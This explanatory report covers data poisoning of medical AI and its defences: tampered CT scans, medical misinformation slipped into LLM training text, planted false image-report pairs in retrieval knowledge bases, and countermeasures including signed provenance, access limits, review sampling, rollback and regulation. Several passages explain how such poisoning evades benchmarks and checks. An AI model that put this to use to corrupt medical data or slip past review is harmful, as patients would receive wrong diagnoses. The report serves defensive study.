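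Mirsky and colleagues also tested a working hospital's network, with the hospital's permission. They took 30 seconds to connect a small computer between a CT scanner and the archive, then scanned a medical dummy. The computer intercepted the scan because the network sent images without effective encryption. Within ten minutes it had also captured the login details of more than 27 staff members. The archive software's supplier, which had over 2,000 installations, told the team that its hospitals did not encrypt this traffic because "it is not common practice".

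The team tested altered scans separately, on public data. They trained a program to add lung nodules to CT scans or remove them, and asked three radiologists to diagnose 80 scans without telling them about the tampering. The radiologists found cancer in 89 of 90 readings of scans with added nodules. They found no cancer in 81 of 90 readings of scans from which the program had removed it. (The paper's introduction gives 94% for removals, but its table of per-patient results works out to 90%.) After learning of the attack, the radiologists judged 20 more scans and still could not consistently tell real nodules from fake ones or find where the program had removed a nodule.

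Whether tampering like this produces a conflict pair depends on when it happens. If someone alters a scan before the radiologist reads it, the radiologist describes the altered scan. The image and the report then agree, so an image-report check would find nothing, even though both are wrong about the patient. If the attacker alters the scan after the radiologist has reported on it, or changes the report instead, the two contradict each other and a check could detect it.

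### Poisoned medical text

The best-known demonstration of poisoned medical data concerns training text. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models. They replaced 0.001% of the training tokens (words or parts of words) with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors, but on the benchmarks that researchers routinely use for medical models, they scored as well as models trained on untampered text.

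A hospital could make the same mistake with a knowledge base if it measured only average performance after each import. Planted pairs affect only the patients for whom the system retrieves them, so the average may hardly change.

Alber and colleagues also screened the models' output against a knowledge graph, a network of established medical facts. This caught 91.9% of the harmful content with an F1 of 85.7%, which implies that about one in five flags was a false alarm. But a knowledge graph, like a medical ontology, doesn't record whether a particular patient has a pleural effusion.

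None of these was a real attack on a clinical knowledge base. Zuo and colleagues simulated theirs, the hospital test used a dummy, and Abtahi and colleagues describe their scenarios as "not documented incidents". This offers little reassurance, because Abtahi and colleagues estimate, from expert judgment rather than measurement, that a hospital would commonly need 6 to 12 months to notice poisoned training data. A hospital without provenance records would also struggle to tell a planted pair from a filing mistake.

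### Signed provenance logs

The guidelines at the end of MedThreatRAG recommend signed provenance logs, expert review of doubtful items, rollback to earlier snapshots and a veto for clinicians. Zuo and colleagues don't work out how these measures would operate.

A signed log depends on hashes. A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single letter in the file gives a completely different hash, and finding another file with the same hash is practically impossible. The person or machine responsible for a pair uses a secret key to sign a statement containing the hashes:

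signature = sign(secret key, hash of image + hash of report + source + time)

Here "+" joins the items into one statement. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the secret key can create it.

Suppose an X-ray has the hash 7f3a and its report, "Small left pleural effusion", has the hash c91e (real hashes are much longer). The signed statement contains both hashes. If someone changes the report to "No pleural effusion", the program calculates a different hash, perhaps 04b7, and the pair no longer matches the statement.

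Unsigned hashes aren't enough to detect tampering. In *Data Integrity of Radiology Images Over an Insecure Network Using AES Technique*, an integrity check on radiology images still passed if someone replaced both the images and the stored check values. A signature prevents this as long as the attacker cannot reach the secret key. Each log entry can also include the hash of the previous entry, so deleting or reordering entries breaks the chain.

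### Write access and review

Restricting who can write to the knowledge base is the most direct protection, though the guidelines do not mention it. Eichelberg and colleagues report that many security guidelines recommend least privilege, giving each person and program only the access they need. A report generator needs to read the knowledge base but not change it. Contributors could submit cases to a holding area, and someone else could then admit them to the knowledge base.

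Everyone with write access also needs a personal account, because a log entry under a shared account doesn't show which person made the change. Until 2004, according to Eichelberg and colleagues, the standard for medical images gave workstations no way to send the archive the identity of the user requesting an image.

Zuo and colleagues recommend that experts review new texts that automatic checks rate as doubtful. But a planted report may not look doubtful, so it would be sensible to review some of the others at random. If a new contributor submits 500 pairs, 20 of them false, and a radiologist reviews 50 chosen at random, the chance that at least one false pair is among them is

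1 − (450/500 × 449/499 × … × 431/481) ≈ 88%

One clear contradiction would be a reason to inspect the whole batch. If only 2 of the 500 pairs are false, the chance of finding one falls to 19%. Random review therefore protects fairly well against a contributor who plants many false pairs, but poorly against one who plants very few. Both figures assume that the radiologist recognizes a false pair, which is more likely when the report denies an effusion than when it slightly changes the severity of a finding.

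The guidelines also recommend perceptual hashing for new images. A perceptual hash, unlike an ordinary one, stays nearly the same when an image changes slightly. Matching hashes could reveal that a new X-ray is a near copy of one already in the collection or in a public dataset, and a reviewer could then compare the two reports. Ordinary chest X-rays look so alike that the hospital would have to test how many false matches the method produces.

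### Snapshots and rollback

A snapshot is a saved copy of the whole knowledge base at one moment. If the hospital discovers planted pairs, it can restore a snapshot from before the attack, and the removed pairs can no longer influence new reports. This is an advantage of retrieval over training, because a model that has learned from false data may need retraining.

Hospitals need to keep snapshots for a long time, because they may not notice planted pairs for months, by which time they may have overwritten every untampered snapshot. Eichelberg and colleagues pass on advice to make backups at least daily, keep copies offline and practise restoring them, but this is mostly meant to help hospitals recover from attacks that lock their files, which they notice at once.

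Rolling back also removes good cases. If a hospital adds 200 pairs a day and discovers an attack after six months, restoring a snapshot from before the attack discards about 36,000 pairs to remove perhaps 100 false ones. With a provenance log, the hospital could instead remove only the pairs that came from the same account or source as the false ones.

Neither method repairs reports that the system has already written. To find these, the hospital needs a record of which stored cases the system retrieved for each patient. It also has to check whether any generated reports were added to the knowledge base as new cases, because these could repeat the false finding in later reports even after the original pair is removed.

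### The clinician's veto

Zuo and colleagues propose letting clinicians veto any retrieved item that influences a patient's care. To allow this, the system must show the radiologist the retrieved cases with their images, and rewrite the draft without any case the radiologist rejects. A radiologist who sees "No pleural effusion" beside an X-ray with an obvious effusion could reject the case in seconds.

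The veto works only if the radiologist checks the retrieved cases. A radiologist who finds nothing odd in the draft report has little reason to open them, and the planted reports in M3Att mostly describe mild, unremarkable findings. A veto is more useful if it also sends the rejected pair for review. Otherwise the system may retrieve the pair again for another patient, whose radiologist may not notice the problem.

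### Signatures and identifiers in DICOM

DICOM, the standard format for medical images, gives every study, series and image its own unique identifier. A report can include the identifier of the study it describes, which lets software match the two. But anyone who can edit an image file can copy the identifier onto a different image, so a match doesn't prove that the pair is genuine.

DICOM has also supported digital signatures since 2001. Mirsky and colleagues consider a signature added by the scanner the best way to detect an altered scan. Some archive software suppliers offered signatures in 2019, but the team had not seen any in use. Signatures protect scans only if the viewing software verifies them.

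*DICOM Structured Reporting and Cancer Clinical Trials Results* (2007) gives one reason for the slow uptake of digital signatures, which is that few organizations had a public key infrastructure, the system for issuing keys and confirming whose they are. The paper adds that collecting signatures in turn from several readers who contribute to the same report is hard, and that each reader would probably need a separate document. This matters in hospitals where a trainee drafts a report and a senior radiologist revises it. Certificates also expire, while a knowledge base may keep a case for decades. Practice may have improved since these papers appeared, but a hospital should not assume that its scanners sign anything.

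### Provenance in FHIR and content credentials

FHIR, the standard for exchanging health records, has a record type called Provenance. A Provenance record points to another record, such as a report, and lists who created or changed it, in what role, when, and from which earlier records. It can also include an optional digital signature. For an image-report pair in a knowledge base, one Provenance record could identify the original report and imaging study, the program that removed the patient's name, and the person who approved the import.

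FHIR defines the format of a Provenance record, but the accuracy of the entries depends on whoever fills them in. An unsigned record is about as trustworthy as the server that stores it, because an attacker who can edit the report there may be able to edit the record too.

Signed content credentials, developed by the industry group C2PA, do a similar job for photographs, video and other media. A signed list of statements describes how a file was created and what happened to it afterwards, and a hash ties the list to the file. The credentials could be useful for teaching files, where images often circulate as ordinary JPEGs, but they are less useful inside a hospital, where DICOM and FHIR already have places for the same information. Editing software can also strip the credentials from a file, so missing credentials are not evidence of tampering.

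### One pair from scanner to knowledge base

Suppose a hospital used all of these means for the X-ray with the small left effusion. This is how the record would build up:

1. The X-ray machine gives the image a unique identifier and signs the image.
2. The archive verifies the signature and stores the file.
3. The radiologist checks that the image is unaltered, writes "Small left pleural effusion" and signs a statement with the hashes of both the image and the report.
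4. An export program verifies both signatures, removes the patient's details, calculates new hashes for the cleaned files and signs them as a pair.
5. The knowledge base verifies the export program's signature before it admits the pair, and checks the hashes again whenever the system retrieves it.

The table shows what happens to the record when something goes wrong.

| Event | Effect on the record |
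|---|---|
| Someone alters the image between the machine and the radiologist | The machine's signature fails |
| Someone changes the report after the radiologist signs it | The report's hash no longer matches |
| Someone attaches another patient's genuine report | The pair no longer matches the radiologist's statement |
| Someone replaces a stored pair and its hashes but has no key | The new pair has no valid signature |
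| An employee with access to the export key signs a false pair | Nothing breaks, but the log shows which key signed it |
| The radiologist signs a mistaken report | Nothing breaks |

Signing the image and report hashes together guards against a swap with another patient's report. If the machine signed only the image and the radiologist signed only the text, both signatures would remain valid after the swap, even though the image and report no longer belonged together.

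### False content with a valid record

A provenance record can show that a report is the one a radiologist signed for this image, but not that the report is correct. A report with an honest mistake also has a valid signature, as does one that a dishonest radiologist falsified.

Abtahi and colleagues describe an extreme version in which an attacker pays 200 to 500 people to visit clinics with scripted medical histories. The clinics record these histories as told, so the false data come from a legitimate source. They have low confidence in this scenario and know of no precedent. It would work better for symptoms than for X-rays, since a healthy visitor cannot easily fake an effusion.

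An image-report check can catch a signed report that plainly contradicts its image, which a provenance record would miss. The check may miss a swapped report that changes only the severity or the follow-up advice, but a provenance record can catch the swap. Neither would catch a mild false finding in a report that an authorized person signed.

### De-identification

Hospitals usually have to remove personal details before they use patients' cases for other purposes, which can destroy the evidence linking an image to its report. De-identification software often replaces the unique identifiers, and if it gives the image and the report unrelated new ones, nobody can later confirm that they belong together.

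Removing a patient's name changes the file, which invalidates any original signature on the whole file. DICOM lets a machine sign only selected parts, such as the pixels, and that signature could survive the removal of the name. A signature on the pixels wouldn't survive blacking out text on the image, shrinking the image or converting it to JPEG.

The export program in the example avoids this by verifying the old signatures before it changes anything and then signing the result. The hospital can keep a confidential table linking the old identifiers to the new ones, so that an investigator can find the original. This approach puts a great deal of trust in one program and its key. A hospital using a public dataset normally cannot access the originals and has to rely on the publisher's work.

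Privacy law can also hinder an investigation. Abtahi and colleagues explain that US and European rules allow hospitals, under certain conditions, to search across patients' records for signs of an attack, but that most institutions avoid large searches of identifiable records because they fear breaking the rules.

### Rules in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) named data poisoning as a threat in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software. Data poisoning means deliberately adding false or maliciously altered data, which includes planting a false pair in a knowledge base. In separate guidance on medical device cybersecurity, revised in June 2025, the FDA recommends that manufacturers protect the integrity of data that a device needs to work safely.

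FDA guidance describes what the agency expects in an application but does not bind manufacturers. US law does require makers of devices that can connect to the internet to have a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses. Abtahi and colleagues conclude that regulators rarely require tests against deliberate attacks. A manufacturer could therefore describe its access controls without trying to plant a false pair in its own system.

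### Rules in the European Union

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate degree. Where appropriate, their makers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, which the article describes as manipulation of the training data. They must do the same for inputs designed to make a model err.

Article 15 does not yet apply to AI in medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, set 2 August 2028 as the start date for high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists medical devices among these products and says the previous deadline was 2 August 2027.

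A system on the market before that date must comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some used in public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The requirements could also change before they apply. The Omnibus lets the Commission limit them where a product's own rules protect people equally well. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) reports that the Commission proposed in December 2025 to make the medical device rules the main framework for such systems.

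It is also unclear how well Article 15 covers a poisoned knowledge base. The stored pairs are not training data in the usual sense, because the model retrieves them without learning from them, but they could count as inputs designed to cause a mistake. The article also requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter a system's output, but an employee with permission to add cases is arguably neither unauthorized nor a third party. The Commission must issue guidelines on applying Article 15, which could settle whether a manufacturer must protect the knowledge base as carefully as the training data.
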